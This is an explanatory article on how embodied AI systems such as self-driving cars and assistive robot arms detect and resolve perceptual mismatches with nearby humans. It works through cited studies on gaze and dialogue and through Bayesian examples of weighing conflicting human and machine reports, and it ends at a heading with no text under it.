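# How an embodied AI should act when it perceives a scene differently from a nearby human

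## What a perceptual mismatch is and why shared control makes it matter

An embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a self-steering car, a surgical robot or a robotic arm fixed to a wheelchair. These machines mostly work near people, who see and hear the same surroundings that the machine detects with cameras and other sensors. A perceptual mismatch is a difference between what the machine and the person take to be present or true in the same scene. Either may be wrong, and occasionally both are.

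Mismatches matter most under shared control, where a human and a machine both influence the same physical action, at once or in turn. A driver and a car that differ on whether a road is clear control the same wheels and often have only seconds to act, too little time to talk it over as two people could.

### Telling a mismatch from other disagreements

Picture a woman with limited use of her hands who steers a robotic arm with a joystick at her kitchen counter. A mug and a glass stand in front of her. She steers toward the mug, which she takes to hold cold water, while a temperature sensor in the gripper registers hot liquid. She and the machine differ about a fact, and a thermometer would settle it. This is a perceptual mismatch. (The hot cup comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, a framework for catching failures between people and robots early.)

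Small changes to the scene produce other kinds of disagreement. Suppose the woman knows the mug is hot and wants to empty it into the sink, but the arm's software infers that she wants a drink and starts moving the mug toward her mouth. The disagreement is then about her goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied that problem with 25 people in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* and found that showing users the inferred goal reduced how often they had to correct the robot. If she instead wants the glass and knows exactly where it stands, but her hand slips on the joystick, only the command is wrong. Or her estimate of the tea's temperature might match the sensor's reading of 60 degrees, but she considers that cool enough to carry while a safety rule in the software treats it as too hot. A better sensor would not remove this disagreement, because it is a difference in judgement about the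 same facts.

The arm's software may receive much the same joystick command toward a hot mug in all these versions, but the remedies differ. Warning the woman that the mug is hot helps if she thinks it is cold, but only irritates her if she knows it is hot and has decided to lift it anyway.

It is easy to mistake the effects of a person's limited view for an odd intention, because a path that looks reckless on a complete map can be sensible for someone who sees only part of it. In *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024) had people steer through a cluttered scene with a restricted field of view and range. A model predicted the operators' behaviour better when it treated what they could see separately from how they chose to move.

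Zhang and colleagues put their own definition in symbols. An instruction *q* carries a set of conditions *C(q)* that must hold if the instruction is to make sense, for instance "the mug is cool enough to grip". Write sat_h(φ) = 1 if condition φ holds in the world as the human assumes it to be, and sat_r(φ) = 1 if it holds in the robot's own record of the world. A mismatch exists when

∃φ ∈ *C(q)* such that sat_h(φ) = 1 and sat_r(φ) = 0.

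This formula covers more than perception. Of the five types of mismatch that Zhang and colleagues list, the one about physical properties clearly fits the kitchen case. The others concern the order of steps, the logic of the task, social norms, and conflicts between several users. A request to enter a private room, for example, can count as a mismatch even when everyone sees the room alike. The formula also judges the human against the robot's record and not the reverse, and even a condition that the robot merely cannot verify counts against the human.

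*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) avoids that by tracking the person's belief, the robot's belief and the true state separately, so either the person or the robot can be wrong. In one of its scenarios, the robot's own errors about the scene amounted to more than a third of its error in estimating what the person believed, so a robot that misreads a scene also judges the person's beliefs about it less accurately. The experiment assumed that people perceive perfectly and identify objects just as the robot does, so real people's beliefs would probably be harder to estimate.

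### Kinds of mismatch

The simplest kind of perceptual mismatch is a missed object. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wheelchair-mounted robot that has no record of a green mug its user is asking for. A silent failure occurs when a machine misses or misreads something and gives no warning because it has not detected the error. Silent failures are a problem for every method in this field, since a machine cannot report a disagreement over an object it has never registered.

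In other cases, both parties detect the object but name it differently. The difference may be only verbal ("cup" versus "mug"), or it may reflect an error about what the object is. The parties may also agree on what the object is but disagree about its state or position, such as whether a drawer is open or whether a cyclist is in the lane or beside it.

In *The Effect of Sensor Errors in Situated Human-Computer Dialogue*, Schuette, Kelleher and Mac Namee (2014) had 17 people type instructions to a simulated robot arm that moved balls and boxes. In 14 of the 20 scenes, the robot missed one object or got its colour or type wrong. People needed an average of 8.3 actions in those scenes, compared with 6.1 in the scenes without errors. On average, four of the 17 people gave up on each scene with an error, or three excluding a scene designed to be impossible, compared with 0.5 on each scene without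 one. The effect depended heavily on which object the error involved. The mismatch could go unnoticed if nobody needed to move that object or mention it as a landmark.

A mismatch can also be about what the other party perceives, as when one side wrongly believes the other has seen something. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues (2014) had 24 people teach a small humanoid robot the secret names of six objects on a table. The robot's vision system failed to recognise between 10% and 90% of the ten objects in view. In half the dialogues, the robot only confirmed or rejected what it heard, with phrases such as "Got it". In the other half, it also described the object it had in mind. People thought they had succeeded in 31 of the 48 dialogues when the robot was terse and in 12 of 48 when it described the object.

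The terse robot had not learned more, so its bare "Got it" had mostly given people false confidence. When most objects were unrecognisable, in dialogues that people considered successful, the terse robot had an average of 2.4 of the six names right and the descriptive robot had 3.7. That gap was statistically marginal, but the evidence for it was stronger in repeat runs in which a researcher corrected the robot's language processing.

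Robots also make the reverse error. *In View or Out of View?* (2026) points out that much work on helpful robot motion assumes the person is watching, and rarely accounts for how their field of view changes during a task. If a robot signals its intention by moving its arm in an arc, a person looking at the stove will miss the signal.

### Causes

Many mismatches come from differences in viewpoint. The woman in the kitchen looks down at the counter, while the camera on the arm points across it. Occlusion is a special case in which something blocks one line of sight, such as a cereal box between the camera and the mug. Differences between sensors also cause mismatches. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) gives an example in which a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects an object low to the ground that the robot's camera just misses and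 a two-dimensional map does not show.

Some errors come from training data, and the system can't fix them by changing position. A classifier that learned to recognise huskies from pictures with snow in the background may rely on the snow rather than the dog. A system not trained on sirens has no category for them, though any pedestrian would turn round on hearing one.

The remaining cause is attention, since a person can miss an object even with a clear line of sight to it. Bhatt and colleagues list the chance of missing an object within viewing range separately from the limits on range and field of view. Machines can also miss objects because of what their designers choose to filter out. In the late 2010s, many partly automated cars tracked mainly moving objects and filtered out stationary ones, which led to serious crashes when something like a stopped fire engine was in the lane.

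The fire engine, husky and siren examples appear in *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2019), a position paper from Microsoft Research and an early general statement of the problem. The paper starts from the usual safeguard against machine error, which is to have a person check the machine. This safeguard fails when the person misses an error, sees an error where there is none, or has no time to act. Amershi and colleagues consider mismatched perception a fundamental cause of these failures. For example, riders who assume that the car perceives everything they do will not think to brake for the fire engine.

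They also argue that because people and machines perceive differently, their mistakes should rarely coincide, so a pair could outperform either alone. They cite a simulated partnership in breast cancer diagnosis, where the human error rate fell by as much as 85% provided that the pair could always tell whose answer to follow. That figure is an upper limit, because knowing whose answer to follow is the hard part. The errors are also not always independent, since fog and darkness impair both cameras and eyes.

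The paper then proposes two design principles. The first is that communication should rely on what both parties can perceive, so a car that detects an object by lidar would mark it on a picture the driver can read. The second is that when the two reach different conclusions, the human should be able to verify the machine's output easily. This leaves the person to decide which conclusion is right. It works for a pathologist who has time to study a slide, but Amershi and colleagues concede that it may not suit split-second decisions. It is also less useful when the person has misread the scene.

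### The perceptual belief problem

Whoever settles a perceptual mismatch needs some idea of what the other party can perceive, and people are often poor at guessing this about robots. *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2021) explains that people need to judge what a robot knows about its surroundings through perception, but most do not understand how its perceptual system works.

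In *Do You See what I See?* (2020), Thellman and Ziemke had already tested it on 155 people. Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot in front of two baskets, one holding a ball. Someone drew a curtain across the robot's view and moved the ball to the other basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before it pointed, to show where they expected it to point. With an opaque curtain, 11 of 13 recorded glances went to the arm nearer the ball's old location, so people assumed the robot could not see through the cloth. With a transparent curtain, the glances split four to six, close to chance.

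People can reasonably assume that a robot with an ordinary camera sees roughly as they do, but the assumption fails for a robot that has radar or whose vision software cannot cope with glass or plastic. In one study, when the robot's behaviour contradicted human-like vision, correct predictions rose with experience, from 26% in the first trial to 64% in the second, and then stayed near 70%. The benefit of written information about what the robot could see was less clear. With it, 63% of predictions were correct, compared with 44% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 38% of trials yielded a usable glance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

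Displaying the limits of a robot's view in the workspace may work better than describing them beforehand. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested four overlays that showed these limits to 41 people during an assembly task. An overlay placed directly in the task space gave the most accurate judgements, although people took longer to interpret it.

A human-like appearance makes this problem worse, but it also occurs with robots that look like machines. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people what explanations they would expect from household robots. Most answers credited the robot with mental capacities such as perceiving or wanting, even when it looked almost nothing like a person, and human-like looks raised the share. Thellman and de Graaf (2023), in *The challenges of first-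 and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report that 19% of participants attributed a robot's behaviour to a belief that a human was deceiving it, although robots of this kind arguably form no beliefs about other people's beliefs.

### Shared control in cars, operating theatres and homes

*Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2022) adopts a definition of shared control in which a person and a robot jointly perform a changing task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. Because each could do the task alone, both have some claim to know what they are doing, and neither can treat the other's input as noise.

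*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* is organised around the distinction between coupled and uncoupled control. Under coupled control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, so the driver feels a disagreement as a tug on the wheel. Under uncoupled control, the driver's movement goes to a computer that decides how far the road wheels turn, so the car can depart from the command with less for the driver to feel. A driver's ability to disagree with the car also depends on the level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise all the time and step in unprompted, and so can disagree at any moment. At level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must answer a takeover request, a signal to resume control (UN rules call it a transition demand). A driver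 who was watching a film then has only seconds to understand the road situation and cannot disagree with the car's view of it until they do.

In robotic surgery, the surgeon typically moves hand controls at a console, and the robot reproduces the movements with small instruments inside the patient. The surgeon sees the tissue through a camera. The robot may have information that the camera view lacks, such as the position of a blood vessel from a scan made before the operation. But the scan can be out of date because tissue shifts during surgery, and blood or smoke can obscure the camera view. Warnings carry risks here too. Matsumoto and Riek note that interrupting a clinician who is examining a patient through a remote robot could lead to worse outcomes.

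Assistive robots work closest to the people they share control with. The arm in the kitchen is physically connected to its user, who can usually check the counter herself. But she may have no other way to reach the mug, so if the arm wrongly refuses to get it, she may have to go without.

### Four responses and a fallback

A machine that has detected a mismatch can respond in four ways, which the hot mug illustrates.

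| Response | What the machine does | In the kitchen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | Acts on the human's view of the scene although its own perception differs | The arm hands over the mug | The sensor was right and she is scalded |
| Flag | Tells the human briefly that it perceives something different | A short spoken alert: "Hot" | She misses it, or tires of false alarms |
| Explain | Tells the human what it perceives and why, so that either party can correct its view | The arm reports the temperature reading and asks her to check | The explanation takes longer than the situation allows |
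| Override | Acts against the human's command or input on the strength of its own perception | The arm keeps away from the mug | The sensor was faulty and she goes without her water |

A machine can combine deferring or overriding, which determine what the arm does, with flagging or explaining, which determine what the woman learns. It might hand over the mug with a warning, or hold back and explain why.

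Overriding the person is the most disputed response. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?*, argues that drivers sometimes misread a situation and that their safety then requires a system that can take authority on its own initiative. Matsumoto and Riek worry about technological paternalism and add that people may abandon a robot that will not do what they want. But their example is a person's preference for less help with washing, whereas the woman who thinks the mug is cold has expressed no wish to burn herself. If the sensor is right, stopping her intrudes less on her choices than overruling a considered decision would.

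Sometimes the machine must act before either party has corrected its view. It then needs a fallback action, such as slowing or holding still, to reduce risk while the mismatch is unresolved. This is easy for the arm, which can stop above the counter and wait. But a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard, so its designers have to find a fallback that suits the surrounding traffic.

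## Detecting that the human sees something else

A machine can observe a scene directly through its sensors, but it has to estimate what a person believes from what they say and do. The woman in the kitchen, for example, never says that she thinks the mug is cold. Besch and colleagues use a term from psychology, "false belief", for a mistaken belief about a fact like hers. Four signals can reveal a false belief: speech, control input, gaze and inaction.

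### Four signals

Speech is the most explicit of these signals. Someone who asks for the green mug presumably thinks there is one. Even a mistaken request can show what a person believes. *BASIS* (2026), a test of AI assistants, gives the example of a user who tries to fix an error by asking to reinstall a software package that is already on the computer. The request shows that the user thinks the package is missing, but the program is actually running in the wrong environment, so reinstalling the package would not fix the error. But speech is slow, and people rarely mention what they take for granted, such as a driver's belief that a junction is clear. Words can also be ambiguous, as when "the cup on the left" could mean the speaker's left or the listener's.

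Control input, such as moving a joystick or pedal, requires no speech and reaches the machine as soon as the person acts. By then, though, the mistaken belief is already affecting the motion. The delay is longer when a driver has to resume control. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of such takeovers, notes that steering and pedal measurements typically show the driver's state only after the driver has regained control. Control input also misleads because, as with the hot mug, different beliefs, goals or slips can produce the same movement.

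Even before a person acts, their gaze can show that they have missed an object. But gaze can also mislead, because people notice things at the edge of their vision and can look straight at an object without noticing it.

Inaction means the person does not do what someone with the machine's view of the scene would do. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of questions about people searching a home, includes a person who walks past a container and later, still without the object they want, does not go back to check it. This suggests they think the object is somewhere else. Inaction is usually the slowest signal, because the machine can infer little from it until the missing action is due. A driver who has not yet braked for a distant red light may plan to brake later, or may expect the car to do it.

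A robot can sometimes wait for clearer evidence that a person is mistaken. In *MindHelper* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, the robot says nothing about a person's false belief until that belief blocks their progress. When the person fails to find an apple, for example, the robot fetches it. A car cannot wait for a driver's mistake to become that obvious.

### From an action to a belief

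To interpret an action, the machine can work out which belief would make it sensible. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

P(belief) is how probable the belief was before the person acted. P(action | belief) is how probable the action would be if the person held that belief. The machine multiplies the two for each candidate belief, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 100%.

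Suppose a driver accelerates towards a junction where the car has detected a cyclist. The table compares three explanations, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of accelerating in that case | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver has not seen the cyclist | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 57% |
| The driver has seen the cyclist and expects to pass first | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
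| The driver has seen the cyclist and means to brake, but presses the wrong pedal | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.3% |

The 0.70 in the last row is the probability that the driver has seen the cyclist and means to brake. That was the most likely case before the driver accelerated, but a driver who meant to brake would accelerate only by pressing the wrong pedal, which is rare. Pressing the wrong pedal would become a more likely explanation if the driver pressed harder as the cyclist got closer, because someone who thought their foot was on the brake would press harder to stop in time.

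The other two explanations remain close in probability, and gaze can help distinguish them. Suppose the eye tracker records no glance at the cyclist. This happens 80% of the time when a driver has not seen a cyclist and 30% of the time when they have. The probability that the driver has not seen the cyclist then rises from 57% to 78%. If the tracker records a glance, the probability falls from 57% to 27%, which is still too high to ignore.

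The calculation can detect a mismatch between what the car and the driver see, but it doesn't show who is wrong. If the car has mistaken a signpost for a cyclist, a driver who correctly sees an empty junction will accelerate, just as a driver who had missed a real cyclist would.

The starting probabilities depend largely on what the person could perceive. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), a man leaves a mug on the kitchen table and goes out, and someone else puts it in the dishwasher. When he returns and looks around, the robot infers that he thinks the mug is still on the table, because he was away when it was moved.

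*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The robot estimates where a person is looking from the direction of their hips and shoulders, and fills in the route they probably took between sightings. It then updates its estimate of their beliefs with every object in their view along that route. The researchers tested this in a simulated house where most objects had moved while the person was out. On average, the robot's estimate of where the person thought an object was located was off by about 0.36 metres. The error was just under 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved, which the researchers attribute to the simulator.

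The probability of an action under a given belief also has to come from somewhere. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use a common rule that treats people as roughly sensible:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is how well action *a* should turn out in situation *s*, given what the person believes, and the sum runs over all available actions. Better actions are more probable, but even bad ones have some probability, to allow for mistakes. If the driver can only accelerate or not, an advantage of 0.4 for accelerating gives it a probability of 60%. An advantage of 2.2 gives 90% and a disadvantage of 6.9 gives 0.1%, which matches the figures in the table.

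Often the machine does not know the person's goal either. The method in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a weight to every combination of a possible goal and a possible starting scene. It multiplies each weight by the probability of each new action under that combination, so the evidence builds up as the person continues. The method can require many weights, since ten goals and a hundred possible scenes make a thousand combinations.

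### Recovering mistaken beliefs from control input

Many earlier methods treated a person's poor control as random error. Reddy and colleagues instead assumed that people act sensibly on a mistaken understanding of how the controls work, and looked for the understanding that best explained their actions. Inferring which objects a person believes are present has the same form.

Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers compared the players' actions with 100 randomly chosen versions of the game's physics. The actions made most sense in a slower game than the real one, as though the players underestimated gravity. Software then replaced each command with the one that would have the effect the player expected. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less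 often. Asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, up from 2.75 without help.

Whether the software recovered the players' actual beliefs is less certain, because nobody could measure them. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study compared the help only with no help, so its results don't show whether the help worked because the software inferred the players' beliefs correctly or because the craft flew more slowly.

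Several beliefs can also explain the same actions equally well. The researchers reduced this problem by recording people on several tasks with known goals, and they report that the correct belief was usually too difficult to recover when the goals were unknown. This seriously limits the method's use in an assistive arm, which often has to infer the goal as well.

*Perception is Only Real When Shared* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2022) similarly suggests that a partner whose action seems unreasonable may perceive the scene differently. In the paper's experiment, a humanoid robot gave people hints as they built Lego towers. In one condition, the robot took account of what the person could see and what both of them already knew. In the other, it indicated the brick that would score highest from its own viewpoint. People did better with the first kind of hint when they and the robot could see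 different things, but they did not rate the robot's behaviour any differently.

### Estimating awareness from gaze

A system that estimates awareness from gaze has to work out what the person looked at and whether they noticed it. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses only what the driver looked at. It cites studies of everyday driving in which about 80% of crashes involved inattention within the preceding three seconds, which leaves a system little time to act.

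Their system has one camera facing the driver and another facing the road. Software estimates the direction of gaze, converts it to a point on the road image and measures the distance from that point to the outline of each object. When several objects are close together, the software relies more on weights for what drivers tend to look at, such as 1.5 for a person and 0.5 for the sky. In a laboratory test where people looked at objects on request, the system named the right one 96% of the time. On recordings of 28 people driving on real roads, it was right 80% of the time for vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights, after using 30% of the frames in each recording to adjust to the driver and the camera positions. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) proposes skipping the point on the road image and predicting the object directly from the driver's face and a list of objects in the scene.

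In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) also tried to estimate whether a person has noticed something. They recorded 24.5 hours of gaze from 23 people watching driving videos with their heads in a chin rest. Other people then watched short clips with the viewer's gaze marked on them, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer was aware of a particular spot. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these ratings, on the assumption that awareness of something increases when a person looks at it and fades afterwards, and that total awareness is limited.

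With a moderately noisy gaze signal, the network's mean squared error was 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for a simpler method that spread each glance over the surrounding area. An error of 0.138 means being off by about one and a half points on the five-point scale. The ratings are also a weak standard, because onlookers guessed from gaze what the viewers had noticed, and nobody asked the viewers themselves.

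In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had twenty people drive in a virtual-reality simulator. Each time the drivers noticed a new vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler, they pressed a button on the steering wheel to report its direction and type, so the researchers could match each press to an object. A neural network then used the last ten seconds of gaze and a map of the objects to predict which ones the driver had not yet reported. The results below are for drivers who were not in the training data.

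| Method | Correct overall | Unreported objects it found | "Unreported" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "unreported" | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Check whether gaze touched the object | 47% | 54% | 41% |
| Earlier method with hand-designed features | 65% | 69% | 66% |
| Neural network | 72% | 77% | 73% |

Judging a driver's awareness of an object by whether their gaze had landed on it was less accurate than assuming that the driver never noticed anything. Drivers' gaze had landed on 46% of the objects they had not reported, and drivers had already reported 59% of the objects their gaze had not landed on in the last ten seconds. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between looking and noticing, because drivers need a moment to press the button and may have looked at some objects more than ten seconds earlier. Even so, a direct glance alone is poor evidence of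 awareness.

The network does better, but more than a quarter of its warnings would be about objects the driver had already reported. In *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, Biswas (2024) combined the awareness estimates with a measure of each object's importance to show how a car could choose its alerts. The demonstration used replayed simulator drives, so it could not test whether such alerts help people as they drive.

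### Finding mismatches through dialogue

Conversation lets a robot compare a person's description of a scene with its own. In the naming experiment by Chai and colleagues, the robot built one graph of the objects and relations the person had mentioned and another of what its vision system had detected, then looked for the best match between them. A mentioned object with no good match suggests that the person and the robot perceive the scene differently. In their sample dialogue, a person asks about a blue can behind a car, and the robot replies that it sees no blue can but does see an unknown blue object there.

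The robot's reply depended on its confidence in the match. At 80% or more, it accepted what the person had told it. Between 25% and 80%, it accepted this tentatively and asked for confirmation, and below 25% it said it could not see the object.

A robot can easily mistake its own language errors for perceptual mismatches. A robot that takes "it" to mean the car instead of the can will attribute a strange belief to the speaker. Across 96 dialogues, the software correctly extracted 81% of the properties people mentioned, such as colours, but it correctly judged whether a phrase introduced a new object or referred to an earlier one only about 65% of the time. When most objects were unrecognisable, this kind of tracking was less accurate for the robot that described objects (61%) than for the terse one (74%), mainly because the descriptions gave people more to refer back to.

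The researchers repeated the 53 unsuccessful dialogues with a person correcting the software's interpretation of what people said. Participants thought they had succeeded in 28 of them, but the robot had learned only 3.3 to 4.8 of the six names on average, depending on the condition. Better language processing therefore helped but did not solve the problem.

A robot can ask questions to check its estimate of what the human sees, but its questions are harder to understand when the two perceive the scene differently. Chai reports in lecture slides that computer-generated descriptions of objects succeeded 80% to 84% of the time when perception matched, and 37% to 45% of the time when the computer relied on automatic object recognition.

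### When the machine has missed the object

These methods compare the person's beliefs with the machine's own record, so they can all fail without any sign that something is wrong. The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* can attribute beliefs to a person only about objects that the robot knows about. Matarese and colleagues likewise assume a fixed set of objects that contains everything relevant.

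Accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Biswas and colleagues took their map of objects from the simulator, which never misses one. When the network had to work from ordinary images, its accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, barely better than always predicting "unreported". A separate object detector might have limited the drop. In the road test by Cao and colleagues, the same software divided the image into objects and supplied the answers used to score the system. If it missed an object, the answers would have omitted that object too.

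The person's behaviour may still show that something is wrong. Suppose a driver brakes hard on a road that the car's record shows as empty. The car considers a wrong pedal, a missed turning and a sudden change of plan, and finds each improbable. The final percentages from Bayes' rule add up to 100% even when every explanation is poor, so the problem is easier to see in the total before division. That total was 0.21 in the junction example, but here it might be only 0.002, which suggests that the true explanation is not on the list.

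*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a theoretical paper about robots that infer people's goals, leaves such actions out of its analysis. It notes that a robot observing one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Not acting may suit a robot arm above a kitchen counter, but it wastes information, since hard braking is evidence of a hazard.

The car can use that evidence by adding the explanation that the driver has seen something the car has missed. Suppose the car gives this a starting probability of 1%, and drivers who see such a hazard brake hard half the time. The product is 0.005, compared with 0.002 for all the other explanations together, so the probability that the car has missed something rises to 71%.

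The car still has not identified or located the object. Gaze could help if the driver keeps looking at a spot that the car has recorded as empty. But a system that favours known objects when a glance is ambiguous, as Cao and colleagues' does, could assign those looks to the nearest car or pedestrian. If the driver has also missed the object, there is no reaction to interpret.

### The privacy cost

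Estimating beliefs requires observing the person closely, and often continuously. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) suggests that records of what drivers look at could also be useful for accident investigations and insurance based on driving data. An investigator might then treat as fact an estimate that a driver never noticed a cyclist, even though the network by Biswas and colleagues was wrong about 28% of objects.

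Other sensors are more intrusive. Azimi and colleagues measured skin conductance, heart activity and brain activity to study how drivers resume control. Such signals can also reveal stress and fatigue, which a driver may not want to share with a carmaker or employer. At home, a robot that tracks what its user has seen has to record where the user goes and which way they face, and it may also record visitors.

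Designers can limit how much data leaves the machine and how long it lasts. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* uses a small language model that can run locally, partly for privacy. Keeping more data does not always improve accuracy. The network by Biswas and colleagues was less accurate with 20 seconds of gaze (69%) than with ten (72%), so a car using it could delete older gaze data without making its estimates worse. Such limits matter most for people who cannot easily refuse to be watched. A driver can choose a car without an eye tracker, but the woman in the kitchen may have to accept the cameras to have the arm.

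## Judging whose perception is more likely right

A driver who believes a junction is empty may be wrong. The car can judge whether it is empty by treating the driver's belief and its own detection as two pieces of evidence, and weighing each by how often it is wrong.

### Combining two conflicting reports

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Let *H* mean that a hazard is present, and let *m* and *h* be the reports of the machine and the human. Bayes' rule then gives

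P(*H* | *m*, *h*) / P(not *H* | *m*, *h*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*m*, *h* | *H*) / P(*m*, *h* | not *H*)]

If neither party's errors depend on the other's, the last fraction splits in two:

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*m* | *H*) / P(*m* | not *H*)] × [P(*h* | *H*) / P(*h* | not *H*)]

The prior odds reflect how common hazards are, before either report is considered. The other two fractions are likelihood ratios, one for each party's report. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a report when there is a hazard, divided by the probability of that report when there is none. A ratio above 1 makes a hazard more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

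In an invented example, a hazard is present in 1% of cases. The machine detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 2% of the cases without one. An attentive human detects 90% and gives false alarms in 5%. Suppose the machine reports a hazard and the human reports that the way is clear. The machine's likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The human misses 10% of hazards and correctly reports "clear" in 95% of the other cases, so the human's ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The posterior odds are 1/99 × 47.5 × 0.105, or about 0.05, so the probability of a hazard is about 4.8%.

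That figure is low because hazards are rare, even though the machine detects 95% of them. Of 100,000 cases, 1,000 contain a hazard, and in 95 of those the machine detects it and the human misses it. In the 99,000 cases without a hazard, the machine gives 1,980 false alarms, and the human correctly reports "clear" in 1,881 of them. The machine therefore reports a hazard while the human reports "clear" in 1,976 cases, and the machine is right in only 95 of them.

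If the human was looking away and would detect only 20% of hazards, their report of "clear" is much weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio rises to 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, close to 1, and the probability of a hazard rises to about 29%.

| Machine reports | Human reports | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazard (attentive) | 90% |
| Hazard | Clear (looking away) | 29% |
| Hazard | Clear (attentive) | 4.8% |
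| Clear | Hazard (attentive) | 0.9% |
| Clear | Clear (attentive) | 0.005% |

When only one of them raises an alarm, the machine's counts for more than the human's only because this machine has the better rates. If their rates were swapped, the human's alarm would count for more.

A car rarely knows for certain whether the driver was looking. If gaze tracking gives a 50% chance that they were, the driver's detection rate averages 55%, and the probability of a hazard is about 19%. Outside a school at the end of the day, where hazards might be present in 10% of cases, the same disagreement with an attentive driver would mean a 36% chance of a hazard. Even a 4.8% chance may justify slowing down, because missing a hazard can do far more harm than braking needlessly.

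### What breaks the calculation

Small errors in these rates can change the result substantially. Suppose the machine's false alarm rate in heavy rain is 10%, not the 2% its designers measured in good weather. The alarm's likelihood ratio then falls from 47.5 to 9.5. The attentive human's "clear" now cancels the alarm exactly, and the probability of a hazard returns to 1%.

Many detectors give a confidence score instead of a plain yes or no. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning the machine is right about as often as its confidence implies. Training can improve calibration, but a designer can still misuse a well-calibrated score. In the example, the machine should report a 32% probability of a hazard after its alarm and before hearing from the human. That figure already accounts for how rare hazards are, so multiplying it by the prior odds again would count the rarity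 twice.

People's confidence is harder to use, because one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". *Does interaction matter?*, a study of pairs of people making visual judgements, describes this as the problem of turning an internal feeling into something others can compare. When a driver tells a car "it's clear", the car has to guess how sure the driver is.

#### Errors that both parties share

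The formula also assumes that the two parties err independently, but fog and low sun can impair both cameras and eyes. The most dangerous effect is false reassurance when the machine and the human agree that the scene is clear. At the rates above, they would both miss 0.5% of hazards if their errors were independent, but 5% if the human missed everything that the machine missed. In the second case, the chance of a hazard after two reports of "clear" would be about 1 in 1,800 rather than 1 in 18,000.

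Shared errors also change the probability that a hazard is real when the machine reports it and the human does not. If the human misses everything the machine misses, the machine is less often the only one to detect a hazard, and the probability falls from the example's 4.8% to 2.6%. Shared false alarms raise the probability instead. If half of the machine's false alarms would also fool the human, the human's "clear" suggests that this alarm is not one that would fool the human, and the probability rises to 8.8%.

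A car can partly account for the link between its errors and its driver's by using separate error rates for different conditions. If it detects fog and uses both sets of error rates for detecting hazards in fog, those rates already reflect much of the link. It can't do this when it doesn't recognise the cause of the errors, such as an advertisement on a van that looks like a person to both of them.

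#### Scenes unlike the training data

Error rates come from past scenes, and a machine can be confidently wrong about a new kind of scene. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, gives the example of a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand, which means something different from one on a post. A system that has learned mostly from signs on posts may detect the sign and still misjudge the situation.

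One remedy is to allow for the chance that the machine's usual rates do not apply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scene is so unfamiliar that the machine would raise an alarm half the time whether or not there was a hazard. Its overall detection rate drops only from 95% to 86%, but its false alarm rate rises from 2% to 11.6%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 47.5 to 7.4. The 20% figure is hard to estimate, because the machine has to recognise that a scene is unfamiliar before it can discount its own report.

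### When two observers beat the better one

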